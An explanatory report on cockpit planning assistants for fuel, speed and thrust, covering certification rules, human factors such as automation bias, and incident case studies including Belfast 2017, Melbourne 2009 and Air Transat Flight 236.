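# Planning Assistants for Cockpit Decisions on Fuel and Thrust: Validation, Failure Modes and Human Factors

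## What cockpit planning assistants do and how aviation judges their risk

A cockpit planning assistant is a computer system that works out a course of action for a flight and recommends it to the pilots. It might recommend a cruising speed that saves fuel, a thrust setting for take-off, a shorter route, when to start slowing down before landing, or an airport to divert to. Airlines already use some of these tools, usually on a tablet, while others have only been used in research aircraft or simulators. The pilots always decide whether to follow the recommendation, which makes the tools fairly easy to approve but makes their safety hard to measure.

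### Fuel, speed and thrust

An airliner departs with considerably more fuel than it needs to reach its destination. Under the EU fuel rule, which appears in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CAT.OP.MPA.100 Use of air traffic services*, the total is made up of several amounts. Trip fuel covers the flight from take-off to landing. Contingency fuel covers unforeseen events and is normally 5% of trip fuel or five minutes of holding, whichever is more. Alternate fuel takes the aircraft to a second airport if it cannot land at the first. The final reserve for a jet is 30 minutes of flight at holding speed, 1,500 feet above the airport. A crew that expects to land with less than the final reserve declares a fuel emergency.

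A hypothetical flight needs 10,000 kg of fuel to reach its destination, 500 kg for contingencies, 1,200 kg to reach the alternate airport, and a final reserve of 1,200 kg, enough for half an hour of holding at 2,400 kg an hour. It therefore needs 12,900 kg at take-off, plus whatever the captain chooses to add.

The 5% is a convention. EASA's *Draft Fuel Implementation Manual* (2025), a non-binding guide, describes how an airline can replace it with a figure based on at least two years of its own flights between the same two cities. The airline picks a coverage, such as 95%, meaning that 95% of past flights stayed within their planned fuel. In the manual's example, one route needs 2,593 kg for that coverage and another only 1,334 kg, because fuel burn varies more on the first. The manual also warns crews that such a figure reflects the usual delays on a route, not today's weather, and the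 same is true of any adviser built on past flights.

Crews continue to make fuel decisions in the air. Under one EU procedure, an aircraft may leave with less contingency fuel if the crew checks the remaining fuel at a fixed point on the route. If enough is left, they continue to the planned destination. Otherwise, they land at a nearer airport to refuel. This calculation is easy, but the decision is harder when an aircraft is holding outside a busy airport, because the crew must guess how long the delay will last and whether the alternate will stay open.

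Choosing a flight's speed means trading fuel against time. Roberson's *Fuel Conservation Strategies* (2007) defines the cost index as the hourly cost of flying, in dollars, divided by the cost of a pound of fuel, in cents. At $1,500 an hour and 50 cents a pound, the index is 30. An index of zero gives the lowest fuel burn, and higher values give a faster flight. The scale in Honeywell Aerospace's *Benefits of NGFMS Gold Package Cost Index and ECON Speeds* (2019) runs to 999.

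Take-off thrust also involves a trade-off, between engine wear and safety margin. A lightly loaded jet on a long runway does not need full thrust, so crews often use less, which keeps the engines cooler and makes them last longer. The calculation must still leave enough margin to stop on the runway, or to climb away if an engine fails. A mistake reduces that margin, and the crew may not notice it until the aircraft is already accelerating. The reference article *Electronic Flight Bag (EFB)* describes a take-off in which the crew entered a wrong figure in the performance calculation and set too little thrust. The aircraft struck its tail and ran off the end of the runway.

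### Information, recommendation and automatic action

Two kinds of computer already do much of this arithmetic. The flight management system (FMS) is the certified onboard computer that holds the route and predicts time, speed and fuel. It uses the cost index to compute economy speeds for climb, cruise and descent, and Honeywell's version also calculates whether better winds would justify a change of altitude. The electronic flight bag (EFB) is a tablet or similar device that has replaced the pilot's case of paper charts and tables. It also runs calculators, including those for take-off thrust.

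Jeppesen, a maker of charts and flight software, sells one such planning assistant. Jeppesen's *Flight Deck in Focus* (2026) explains that the performance model inside an FMS comes from test flights of a new airframe, while real aircraft age and gather drag. Jeppesen therefore builds a fuel curve for each aircraft from its recorded flights. The pilot enters weight, temperature and flight level on the tablet, or lets the aircraft supply them, and receives a cost index to use. Jeppesen, which has a commercial interest in the result, puts the typical saving at 1 to 2% of fuel burn. It measures savings by comparing fuel use before and after an airline switches the function on, and this comparison has to allow for changes in weather, load and routes.

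A scheme by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, which Xu (2021), in *User Centered Design (VII)*, uses in a review of cockpit automation, helps to place such tools. It divides the path from information to action into four stages: gathering information, putting it together, choosing an action and carrying it out. A display of winds along the route belongs to the first two stages. A proposed cost index of 22 is a choice of action, so it is a recommendation, and this is where planning assistants sit. The autothrottle, which moves the engine controls to hold a speed, carries an action out. (EASA's proposed levels for AI run in a similar order, from assisting the crew to acting under their supervision.)

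The borders between information, advice and automatic action are less firm in practice. A list of nearby airports is information, but if the software puts the best one on top, a busy pilot will probably read it as advice. A recommendation can also turn into automatic action within seconds. With Jeppesen's tool, the pilot reads a number from the tablet and types it into the FMS, and the aircraft can then fly the resulting speeds by itself. The pilot is the only check between an uncertified application and the certified computer. This matters a great deal for take-off thrust or a diversion airport, but little for a cost index, because a poor value wastes some fuel or time and the routine fuel checks would expose anything worse.

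### Grading a system by the effect of its failure

Aviation regulators grade equipment by the effects its failure would have. They call each effect a failure condition and require worse ones to be rarer. The table is based on *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large aircraft from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Class | Effect on aircraft and occupants | Effect on the pilots | Highest average probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
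|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work, such as a routine change of flight plan | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more work, or conditions that make them less efficient | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | So much work or distress that nobody can rely on them to finish their tasks | 10⁻⁷ |
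| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | 10⁻⁹ |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the last figure from a goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could kill, each may occur at most once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to fly that long. By contrast, each of those aircraft could have three minor failures a year. The FAA does not ask for a calculation for minor failures, but it requires that no single failure be catastrophic, whatever its probability.

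These numbers suit parts that wear out, which software does not. A software mistake is present from the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex one because nobody can list all of its states. It relies instead on development assurance, which means controlling how people specify, build and check the system, with more rigour where failure would be worse.

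DO-178C is the usual standard for airborne software. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code and to a test, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Level A adds the most demanding tests and more checks by people who did not write the code. Much of this work is verification, which shows that a system meets its specification. Validation is a separate task that shows the specification serves the real need. Both are manageable for an economy speed because there is a formula to check against. "Recommend the best airport" is much harder to specify because the best choice depends on weather, runway, fuel, the fault on board and the needs of a sick passenger.

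### Certified equipment and tablet applications

An FMS function goes through all of this as part of the aircraft's approved design, but an EFB application does not. Under FAA's *AC 120-76E* (2024), an EFB application needs no certification as part of the aircraft if its failure would have at most a minor effect and it does not replace required equipment. The European system is similar. EASA's *AMC 20-25A Airworthiness considerations for Electronic Flight Bags (EFBs)* (2019) covers the approval of devices built into the aircraft, while the rules for airlines cover the use of applications. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.141(b) Use of electronic flight bags (EFBs)* sorts applications into type A, which have no safety effect, and type B, which have at most a minor one. An application with a worse failure condition does not qualify as an EFB application.

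The *EFB approval checklist* (2026) from North Macedonia's Civil Aviation Agency repeats the EU rule and shows what an inspector looks for. Neither malfunction nor misuse of a type B application may have consequences worse than "minor". If the application is not on the regulator's list of accepted types, the airline must show that the application's failure conditions are no worse than minor. The interface between pilot and machine is also assessed.

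So a developer has good reason to keep a planning assistant on the tablet, and Jeppesen advertises that its tool requires no change to FMS software. But the grade of "minor" depends on what one expects of the pilots. Under the British text, an airline working out the effect of a failure may take account of crew procedures and training that would soften it. If an application recommends an airport whose only runway has closed, a crew that reads the airport notices may lose only a minute picking another. With the same software fault, a crew that finds out on arrival may be down to its final reserve with nowhere to land.

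### The pilot as the safeguard

Under FAA guidance for certified systems, the manufacturer must show that the crew will recognise a failure and can be expected to act in time if safety depends on their response. Specialists and test pilots judge this, using simulator trials in complex cases. If the signs are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew takes the correct action. It includes no probability of crew error, because the FAA does not currently consider such figures feasible.

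Relying on the pilot to catch a failure is reasonable when a screen goes dead or a warning light comes on. Bad advice is harder to catch because it comes with no warning light and looks just like good advice. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, observe that safety analysis has traditionally counted the human operator only as a protection against hazards, although humans fail too.

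Workload is the mental and physical demand of a task relative to what the pilot can give. It has no agreed formal definition, and researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX questionnaire. A late change of runway raises workload sharply because the pilots must reprogram the FMS, brief a new approach and answer the controller, all while descending. An assistant can take over some of that work, but checking its advice adds work. Wang and Pinto note that very low workload is also unsafe, since performance drops when people have too little to do.

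Situation awareness means knowing the present state of the flight and what it will lead to. A captain who reads 3,000 kg on the fuel gauge has situation awareness only if they also know that ten more minutes of holding will rule out the alternate. Xu cites an analysis of 18 studies in which more automation improved performance and lowered workload but also reduced situation awareness and manual skill. The loss of situation awareness is a problem for a planning assistant because pilots need it to notice when a recommendation makes no sense.

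Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself, as when a pilot picks the airport at the top of a tool's list without opening its weather report. It is one cause of over-reliance, which is following advice the pilot should have rejected. A crew that sets thrust from a tablet's calculation for the wrong weight has over-relied on the tablet, whether because of bias or because there was no time to check. Under-reliance is the opposite error. Pilots who have seen a tool propose several useless shortcuts may ignore the one that would have prevented a fuel emergency.

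A rough calculation shows how much safety depends on pilots rejecting bad advice. Suppose an application gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 flight hours, the rate that the FAA's scale allows for a minor failure, and that following it would be hazardous. The rate of harm is the rate of bad advice multiplied by the share that pilots follow, so to meet the target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, they could follow only one bad recommendation in 10,000. If the result would be catastrophic, they could follow only one in a million. To show even the first figure with 95% confidence, researchers would have to present pilots with about 30,000 bad recommendations and see every one rejected. No simulator study is close to that size, and in existing studies pilots have followed wrong advice far more often than one time in 10,000.

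The calculation also understates the assistant's risk in one respect, because it uses a single average for how often pilots are fooled by bad advice. Xu describes many automated systems as brittle, working well in the situations their designers foresaw and poorly just outside them. Bad advice will therefore tend to cluster on unusual flights, when the crew is busiest and least able to check it.

Pilots without an assistant also misjudge fuel and choose poor airports, and nobody holds them to one error in a billion hours. An assistant that is sometimes wrong could still make flying safer if it prevented more mistakes than it caused. Testing this requires comparing crews with and without the tool, including in cases where the tool is wrong.

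## Take-off thrust from a wrong temperature: Belfast, 2017

On 21 July 2017 a Boeing 737-800 of the Canadian airline Sunwing took off from Belfast for Corfu with far too little thrust. It used the entire runway, and one of its tyres hit a light 29 metres past the end. Both pilots had calculated the take-off correctly on their tablets, but the crew then typed one wrong temperature into the FMS. Nobody was hurt, and the flight continued to Corfu.

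The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) learned of the event three days later, after newer flights had overwritten the data on both flight recorders. Its *Report on the serious incident to Boeing 737-86J, C-FWGH* (2018) therefore reconstructs the take-off from radar, airport cameras and an automatic engine report.

### From −52 °C to too little thrust

Take-off thrust on a 737 depends on N1, the speed of the engine's large front fan, expressed as a percentage. The FMS calculates the N1 target from two temperatures. One is the outside air temperature, which determines how fast the fan must turn to give the engine's rated thrust. Cold air is denser, so the fan can turn more slowly. The other is the "assumed temperature", a deliberately high figure that crews enter when they do not need full thrust. The FMS then lowers the N1 target so that the engine gives only the thrust it could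 produce on a day that hot.

The outside temperature at Belfast was 16 °C. The commander correctly entered the assumed temperature of 48 °C given by the tablets. But while updating the figures after a delay to change the nose tyres, he entered the outside temperature as −52 °C, which was the forecast for the top of the climb and appeared on the front page of the flight paperwork. The crew had made the same kind of mistake before the delay, when they entered −47 °C, the forecast for a point slightly further along the route.

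The AAIB could not establish why the wrong temperature was entered. A pilot may have read the wrong line, or typed the top-of-climb temperature, which another FMS page asks for, into the wrong field. The first assumed temperature was 47 °C, so the pilots also had that number in mind, though with the opposite sign to the figure entered.

With −52 °C in the field, the FMS set a target of 81.5% N1 instead of the correct 92.7%. A rough calculation reproduces the error. At a given air pressure, thrust depends approximately on fan speed divided by the square root of the absolute temperature. −52 °C is 221 kelvin and 16 °C is 289 kelvin, and the square root of 221/289 is 0.875. Multiplying 92.7% by 0.875 gives 81.1%, within half a percentage point of the FMS target. That target would have been about right in air at −52 °C, but at 16 °C it gave only 60% of the engines' maximum rated thrust.

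The aircraft had 2,654 metres of runway. It reached the speed for lifting the nose with about 300 metres left, left the ground at the very end of the runway and climbed extremely slowly. The crew applied full thrust only when they were 4 km beyond the runway and about 800 feet up. There were few obstacles in the aircraft's path, and the ground sloped down away from the airport.

Boeing calculated what would have happened if an engine had failed at V1, the last speed at which a crew can decide to stop. Without more thrust from the other engine, the aircraft could not have climbed. If the crew had braked instead, the aircraft would have run off the end of the runway at about 80 knots, under the standard assumptions of two seconds to react and no reverse thrust. This was potentially catastrophic on the regulators' scale.

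### Why the pilots did not notice or add thrust

Steve Jarvis, a human factors specialist commissioned by the AAIB to study the crew's behaviour, found that the wrong temperature disappeared from view as soon as the pilots moved to another FMS page. Only the N1 target remained, as a marker on the engine gauge. During take-off, pilots glance at the gauge to see whether the needle has reached the marker. In this case it had. A target in the low 80s did not look strange, especially to a crew used to Canadian winters.

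The slow acceleration was no easier to detect. People are poor at sensing acceleration, and it differs on almost every flight because weights and runways vary. The co-pilot even remembered the speed trend arrow as longer than normal, which would have meant faster acceleration. The first reliable clue was the centreline lights ahead, which change from white to alternating red and white for the last 900 metres of the runway. The aircraft should have been close to flying by the time it reached that point. Neither pilot knew the runway well.

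Pilots rarely move the thrust levers during take-off because the autothrottle does it, so pushing them forward seems obvious only in hindsight. Pilots take their hand off the levers at V1, and in training for engine failures they learn to continue a sluggish take-off without touching them. This crew also did not know what was wrong. As far as they knew, they might have started from the wrong point on the runway. Speeding up towards a visible danger goes against instinct. The commander believed that he had selected full thrust, but he may only have pressed the take-off buttons, which do not move the levers above 84 knots. Jarvis concluded that many crews would have reacted the same way.

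His conclusion weakens the assumption in safety analyses that a crew will catch a recognisable failure in time. At Belfast, two qualified and apparently rested pilots had an hour to find the wrong temperature and missed it. Once the aircraft was moving, they could hardly have recognised the problem before it was too late to stop safely.

### A correct calculation from a wrong input

The FMS worked as specified. Engineers could have run every possible temperature through the thrust calculation, compared the results with the engine data and found nothing wrong. The flaw was in the specification itself, which allowed the FMS to accept a temperature 68 degrees away from the real one. Verification only checks a system against its specification, so only validation could have exposed the flaw. Engineers needed to ask what pilots would actually type and how the FMS should respond to a wrong entry.

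Any planning assistant that relies on someone else to supply the weight, wind or runway has the same weakness, because it can pass every test of its arithmetic and still give dangerous advice when one of those inputs is wrong.

The crew's tablets had calculated the correct N1, 92.7%, but the results page did not display it. The paper flight log listed 93.3% as a backup, but the airline required pilots to use that figure only if a tablet was unavailable. Boeing told crews in its manual to verify N1 but did not explain how.

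At Melbourne eight years earlier, the wrong figure was entered into the tablet itself. On the night of 20 March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340-500 bound for Dubai with 275 people on board entered a take-off weight 100 tonnes too low, and the tablet returned settings for a much lighter aircraft. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that none of the later checks caught the error, Australian Aviation reported. The tail struck the ground and the aircraft became airborne only after the end of the runway, according to SKYbrary's *A345, Melbourne Australia, 2009*. The crew dumped fuel over the bay and returned to land, as the investigator Ballard (2021) recounts in *A340 Tailstrike Melbourne Airport*.

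A check that starts from the wrong figure cannot catch this kind of error. If a second pilot compares the thrust and speeds in the FMS with those on the tablet, they will match because both come from the same weight, so the comparison rules out only a copying mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that two pilots work separately and then compare results, and that each mistypes the weight once in 1,000 flights. A mistyped weight gets through only if both make the same mistake on the same flight, which would happen less than once in a million flights if their errors were independent. If both instead read the weight from a load sheet that is wrong once in 10,000 flights, their results will agree even when the sheet is wrong, and a wrong weight will get through at least 100 times as often.

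EASA's *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025), a proposal for new rules, sorts 118 investigated events from 1998 to 2023 by type of error. A small share involved a wrong temperature. The table groups EASA's categories.

| Error | Events | Accidents | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong runway, starting point or runway length | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong weight or balance | 45 | 14 | 2 |
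| Wrong outside or assumed temperature | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong thrust selection, speeds or trim | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Seven of the ten temperature errors involved the outside temperature, as at Belfast. The counts leave out take-offs that nobody reported. When the equipment maker Honeywell analysed recorded take-offs for a warning system, it found two abnormal ones that had not been reported.

### What each defence would have caught

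Since February 2016, Boeing had been offering airlines software to catch the kind of error made at Belfast. About a minute after the first engine starts, the software compares the typed temperature with a sensor reading. If they differ by more than six degrees, the FMS deletes the temperature, the thrust reduction and the take-off speeds, and a warning light comes on in front of each pilot. The autothrottle then has no target and will not engage for take-off. When the AAIB repeated the Belfast entries in a simulator with this software, the check detected the error.

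The Sunwing aircraft had an older version. The check also needed a display update, which reached airlines in January 2017. Boeing estimated that the two changes together would take 6.8 hours per aircraft. It recommended them but could not require airlines to make them, so the AAIB asked the FAA to do so. New 737s of that generation had come with both since October 2016. The check also covers temperatures sent by data link. In two of three earlier cases that Boeing had described to crews, an automated weather service supplied the wrong temperature and the pilots accepted it, so the error can occur even when nobody types the temperature.

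A sensor comparison would have helped at Melbourne only if the aircraft could weigh itself. EASA has accepted an industry standard for onboard weighing systems since 2020, but they are not among the functions it now proposes to require.

Plausibility limits are easier to add because they need no sensor. The software rejects a value outside a sensible range or asks the crew to confirm it. But a fixed temperature range has to allow for a winter departure from Siberia, so it might well include −52 °C. A limit based on the airport and the month would easily have caught the entry. A weight entered 100 tonnes too low can still be normal for a long-range aircraft carrying little fuel, so the software can detect the error only by comparing the weight with other data, such as the fuel actually in the tanks.

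Airbus offers checks of this kind under the name Take-off Surveillance. They detect out-of-range weights and inconsistent speeds, and one function predicts whether the aircraft will lift off within the runway ahead of it. A prediction based on the Belfast crew's −52 °C would probably have indicated that the runway was long enough. The function also cannot detect that building work has shortened a runway.

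If the tablet had displayed the N1 it calculated, comparing it with the FMS value would have exposed the Belfast error. The pilots would have seen 92.7% on one screen and 81.5% on the other. Some airlines already made this comparison, and Sunwing and several British operators introduced it afterwards. It also catches a wrong assumed temperature or thrust selection in the FMS. It would not have caught the Melbourne error, because both computers would have calculated thrust for the same wrong weight. A second calculation exposes a mistake only if the first doesn't share it, so it needs its own source for the weight, temperature and runway.

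Monitoring the acceleration avoids the problem of shared data because it measures what the aircraft is doing. Honeywell adapted its ground-proximity warning unit, which most airliners already carry, to do this. The company used 73,669 recorded 737 departures to find the lowest acceleration to expect on a normal take-off. The unit acts as a simple runtime monitor, comparing the actual acceleration with that value at 70 to 80 knots without using anything the crew has typed.

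In the AAIB's simulator, with the Belfast thrust setting, the unit gave a warning at about 75 knots, and the pilots stopped with 1,670 metres of runway left. In further runs, it warned only at settings up to about 84.5% N1, so it would not have warned at 86%, although the aircraft needed 92.7%. The unit should also have warned at Melbourne, since a heavy aircraft accelerates slowly on thrust meant for a lighter one, but the AAIB did not test that case. It would miss most take-offs from the wrong starting point, because the aircraft accelerates normally but has too little runway.

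A false alarm could cause an accident by making the crew brake hard at high speed. The US airline industry rejected acceleration monitors in the early 1970s because it feared such accidents. Warning at 75 knots, when stopping is still easy, removes much of the danger.

### Rules and standards in 2025 and 2026

Few airliners have the full set of protections. At the end of 2024, according to EASA, every Airbus A350 had the entry checks, the runway check and an acceleration monitor. Airbus also offers the runway check on the A320 and A330, but only 4% of A320s and 3% of A330s had it. Boeing and Embraer were still developing such functions for new aircraft.

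EASA's 2025 proposal would require entry and position checks on all new large aeroplane designs. Some would also need acceleration monitoring, but business jets and regional turboprops would not. Aircraft of existing designs would have to comply if built from about 2033. Manufacturers opposed a requirement to refit older aircraft, citing technical obstacles and cost, and EASA did not propose one. It therefore expects it to take 25 years from when the rules take effect for 92% of the fleet to have the functions.

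EASA estimates that they could have prevented almost 90% of the 118 events. The estimate comes from looking back at known errors, and an alert prevents an accident only if the crew responds correctly. It still marks a change of position, because in 2018 EASA told Dutch investigators that nobody had shown such monitoring to be feasible.

The technical standard, which the American standards body RTCA is drafting with its European counterpart, is taking longer than planned. RTCA's *SC 244 WG 129 Plenary Meeting Minutes Meeting 6* (2025) record that EASA expected its rule to become less prescriptive. EASA also conceded that it may be too difficult to predict during the take-off run how much runway the aircraft would need after an engine failure. RTCA's *SC 244 wWG 129 Meeting Minutes Mtg09* (2026) show that members were still discussing basic definitions. The draft has since gone to peer review,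 and the group aims to finish by the end of March 2027, according to the UK CAA's *AAIB Report Boeing 737-800, G-JZHL*, which records the CAA's response to an earlier low-thrust take-off.

Another take-off with too little thrust occurred at London Luton on 22 April 2025, after the crew of a Boeing 737-8 agreed to start from a taxiway partway along the runway. According to *Boeing 737-8 G-CRUX* (2026), from the British flight safety body UKFSC, the shorter run required 85.2% N1, but the crew had not updated the FMS correctly and took off with 82.1%. The AAIB (2026) found that the aircraft was 13 feet up at the end of the runway. A temperature check would not have caught the error, which concerned the runway, and a shortfall of three percentage points might not have triggered an acceleration monitor. Comparing the FMS with a fresh tablet calculation would have revealed the error.

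The UK CAA's *Take-off Performance* (2026), a July notice to airlines, warns that automation may accept and fly wrong data as though it were correct. The regulator considers crew procedures and cross-checks the main defence for now. It tells crews to stop and redo the whole calculation if the runway changes while they are taxiing, and to refuse the change if they don't have time. It also asks airlines to search their recorded flight data for slow take-offs. This can reveal errors that crews never noticed, but only after the flight.

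## Two fuel emergencies and what an adviser would have needed to know

Fuel emergencies usually develop over an hour or more, so a crew has time to use advice if it is correct, whereas they have only seconds to notice that an aircraft is accelerating too slowly. Two fuel emergencies show what a planning assistant would have needed to get right. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus ran out of fuel over the Atlantic because of a leak that its crew did not recognise. In 2025 a Ryanair Boeing landed at Manchester with 363 kg of fuel left. Its crew knew how much fuel they had, but not whether they would be able to land on the next approach.

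### Air Transat Flight 236

The Airbus A330 left Toronto for Lisbon on 24 August 2001 with 306 people on board. A week earlier, mechanics had replaced the right engine and used parts from two different versions of the engine, which left a fuel tube pressing against a hydraulic line. The tube ruptured after 67.5 flight hours. *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), by the Portuguese accident investigation agency GPIAA, gives the times in Coordinated Universal Time and the fuel quantities in tonnes.

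The aircraft took off at 00:52 with 46.9 tonnes of fuel. The plan included 5.5 tonnes more than the rules required. Flight recorder data later showed that the leak began at 04:38. The pilots noticed their first sign of it at 05:03, when they saw odd oil readings on the right engine and discussed them by radio with the airline's maintenance centre.

At 05:33 an advisory message appeared. When the pilots closed the engine page on their systems display, the fuel page replaced it and showed that the tanks in the two wings were out of balance. They opened the crossfeed, a valve that lets one wing's tanks supply both engines, and switched off the pumps in the right wing. This corrects an ordinary imbalance, but the leak was at the right engine, so fuel from the left wing now escaped there too.

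By 05:45 there was too little fuel to reach Lisbon, and the crew turned towards Lajes in the Azores. Three minutes later they had 7.0 tonnes left. Cabin crew looked for fuel leaking from the wings and engines, but it was dark and they saw none. At 05:54 the pilots switched to feeding both engines from the right wing tanks, partly in case the leak was in those tanks. Soon afterwards they had 4.8 tonnes left, 12 tonnes less than planned.

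The right engine stopped at 06:13, 150 miles from Lajes. The left one stopped at 06:26, with 65 nautical miles to go and the aircraft at about 34,500 feet. The pilots glided for 19 minutes, made a full turn and several S-turns to lose height, and landed hard at about 200 knots. Everyone survived, though 18 people were hurt in the evacuation, two of them seriously.

### Finding a leak by subtraction

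Each engine has a meter that measures the fuel flowing into it, and a computer can add up the flow to find how much the engines have burned since take-off. The check for a leak is then a subtraction:

missing fuel = fuel at take-off − fuel burned − fuel on the gauges

On an aircraft without a leak, the starting fuel minus the fuel burned and the fuel remaining stays close to zero. The flight plan gives a rough figure for what Air Transat's engines had burned. If the 4.8 tonnes remaining was 12 tonnes below plan, the planned figure was 16.8 tonnes, and the engines should have burned about 30.1 tonnes in five hours, or 6 tonnes an hour. The missing fuel was therefore 46.9 − 30.1 − 4.8 = 12 tonnes. It had escaped in about 76 minutes, so the leak averaged over 9 tonnes an hour, more than both engines together were burning.

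Gauges and meters are slightly inaccurate, so an alert needs a threshold. Software set to warn the crew once a tonne was missing would have done so within seven minutes, at about 04:45, if the fuel had leaked at that average rate. The advisory came 48 minutes later. A leak that started slowly would have taken longer to trigger the warning, and a leak of 300 kg an hour would take more than three hours.

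The way the discrepancy changes also helps to identify the cause. A mistake in the take-off fuel produces a discrepancy that stays the same throughout the flight. A failed gauge will often produce a sudden jump, while a leak makes the discrepancy grow. A flow meter that reads 1% low also makes it grow, but at a fuel flow of 6 tonnes an hour this adds only 60 kg an hour. The subtraction misses fuel that escapes after passing the meter, because the meter counts it as burned. To detect such a leak, the software would have to check whether one engine was apparently using far more fuel than the other for the same thrust.

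Range advice depends on the same comparison. The table shows estimates of what three simple planning assistants would have calculated at 05:48, when the aircraft was about 350 nautical miles from Lajes. The estimates assume that the engines burned 6 tonnes an hour and the aircraft covered 8 nautical miles a minute.

| Data used | Fuel on board | Rate of loss | Tanks empty at | Resulting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
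| Take-off fuel and engine flow | 17.5 t | 6 t an hour | 08:43 | Continue to Lisbon |
| Gauges, with normal engine flow | 7.0 t | 6 t an hour | 06:58 | Divert to Lajes and land with 2.6 t |
| Both, compared with each other | 7.0 t | 15 t an hour | 06:16 | Lajes is out of reach unless the leak stops |

The aircraft actually had 0.6 tonnes left at 06:15. Following the first assistant's advice would have been disastrous, though a crew looking at the gauges would probably have rejected it. The second assistant is more dangerous in practice because its advice sounds sensible. It has the right quantity and airport, but the almost half an hour of spare fuel it predicts will have leaked away before the aircraft arrives. Neither assistant would have indicated any uncertainty, since neither had a second figure to check against the first.

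The third calculation also changes what the crew should do, because diverting alone was not enough. If they had shut down the right engine at 05:48 and cut off its fuel supply, the left engine could have used the remaining 7.0 tonnes. Even at 6 tonnes an hour, that would have lasted 70 minutes, and Lajes was less than an hour away on one engine.

### Disbelieving a correct gauge

The pilots reportedly suspected a computer fault. They told the maintenance centre that they could not explain the low readings. This was partly under-reliance on a correct indication. The crew believed the gauges enough to turn towards Lajes, a turn without which the aircraft would have come down in the sea, but they did not accept that it was leaking fuel. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-243 C-GITS, Friday 24 August 2001* reproduces the investigators' finding that the failure to carry out the fuel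 leak procedure was the key factor in the tanks running dry.

Their doubt is understandable. They had left with plenty of fuel, the first odd readings concerned oil, and the cabin crew had looked for a leak and found nothing. FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew* reports that the investigators also blamed the aircraft's central warning system for giving no clear indication of a leak. They asked for a warning whenever the fuel used by the engines and the fuel on board begin to diverge, which the subtraction above would detect.

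A more recent leak suggests that the problem is not limited to one crew or one aircraft type. On 24 April 2025 a Ryanair Boeing 737 flying from Venice to Manchester leaked fuel and diverted to London Stansted. AeroInside's *Ryanair B38M near London on Apr 24th 2025, fuel leak* (2026) quotes the AAIB's conclusion that the pilots had balanced the tanks from memory without considering a leak, which delayed the diagnosis. Once they had confirmed the leak, they chose not to shut down the affected engine, although the checklist directed them to. They then used reverse thrust on landing, which AAIB (2026) found increased the risk of fire.

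So a correct diagnosis does not guarantee the correct response. Shutting down a working engine at night over the ocean because a computer recommends it is frightening, and if the gauge is at fault, the shutdown makes the flight more dangerous. A crew would need a great deal of trust in a planning assistant to act on its recommendation alone. They would be more likely to act if the screen also showed the calculation: 46.9 tonnes at take-off, 29.4 burned, 17.5 expected, 7.0 on the gauges. The crew could check those figures in under a minute. Before 05:33, while the crossfeed was still closed, the assistant could also have shown that the right tanks were emptying faster than the right engine was burning fuel, so the crew would have known which side to suspect.

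### Ryanair Flight 3418

On 3 October 2025, during Storm Amy, a Boeing 737-800 operated by Ryanair's subsidiary Malta Air flew from Pisa to Prestwick, near Glasgow, with 171 passengers and six crew. The AAIB classed the event as a serious incident and published its final report on 24 September 2026, according to Ottopagine's *Ryanair da Pisa atterrò con 363 chili di carburante*.

The crew had prepared for bad weather by loading about two tonnes of extra fuel and choosing Manchester, where conditions were better, as their preferred alternate. At Prestwick they abandoned two approaches because of warnings of windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. The first warning came at 264 feet above the ground and the second at 50 feet. Infobae's *El caso del avión de Ryanair que aterrizó en Manchester* (2026) reports that operating rules did not allow a third attempt in those conditions.

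Manchester then refused to take them, although the airport's policy was to accept such flights if it had room. The AAIB could not establish why, but the refusal "appeared to have resulted from a breakdown in communication between units within Manchester airport", as quoted in LBC's *Ryanair plane narrowly escaped disaster after landing with just three minutes left*.

The crew rejected Glasgow because its weather resembled Prestwick's, and asked for Edinburgh. Dagens PS's *Ryanair-plan landade med nästan tomma tankar efter kommunikationsmiss* reports that the Edinburgh forecast contained no windshear warning but noted that other aircraft had abandoned landings. Edinburgh took five minutes to agree. During the wait, according to the Greek account *Πανικός σε πτήση*, the pilots discussed declaring an emergency to get into Manchester but decided their situation did not yet meet the threshold.

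A third windshear warning, at about 745 feet, ended the Edinburgh approach. The aircraft now had 2,164 kg of fuel. The pilots estimated that they would reach Manchester with 500 to 700 kg, but when they entered the route into the FMS, it predicted 300 kg. Both figures were below their final reserve of 1,101 kg, so they declared a fuel emergency, and this time Manchester cleared them to come at once. They landed at 20:51 local time with 363 kg.

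News outlets' estimates of how long 363 kg would last ranged from three to ten minutes of flight. The half-hour final reserve works out at 37 kg a minute, so the fuel would have lasted about ten minutes in a hold. Climbing away from another failed approach uses fuel much faster, and the AAIB thought there was probably not enough to do that.

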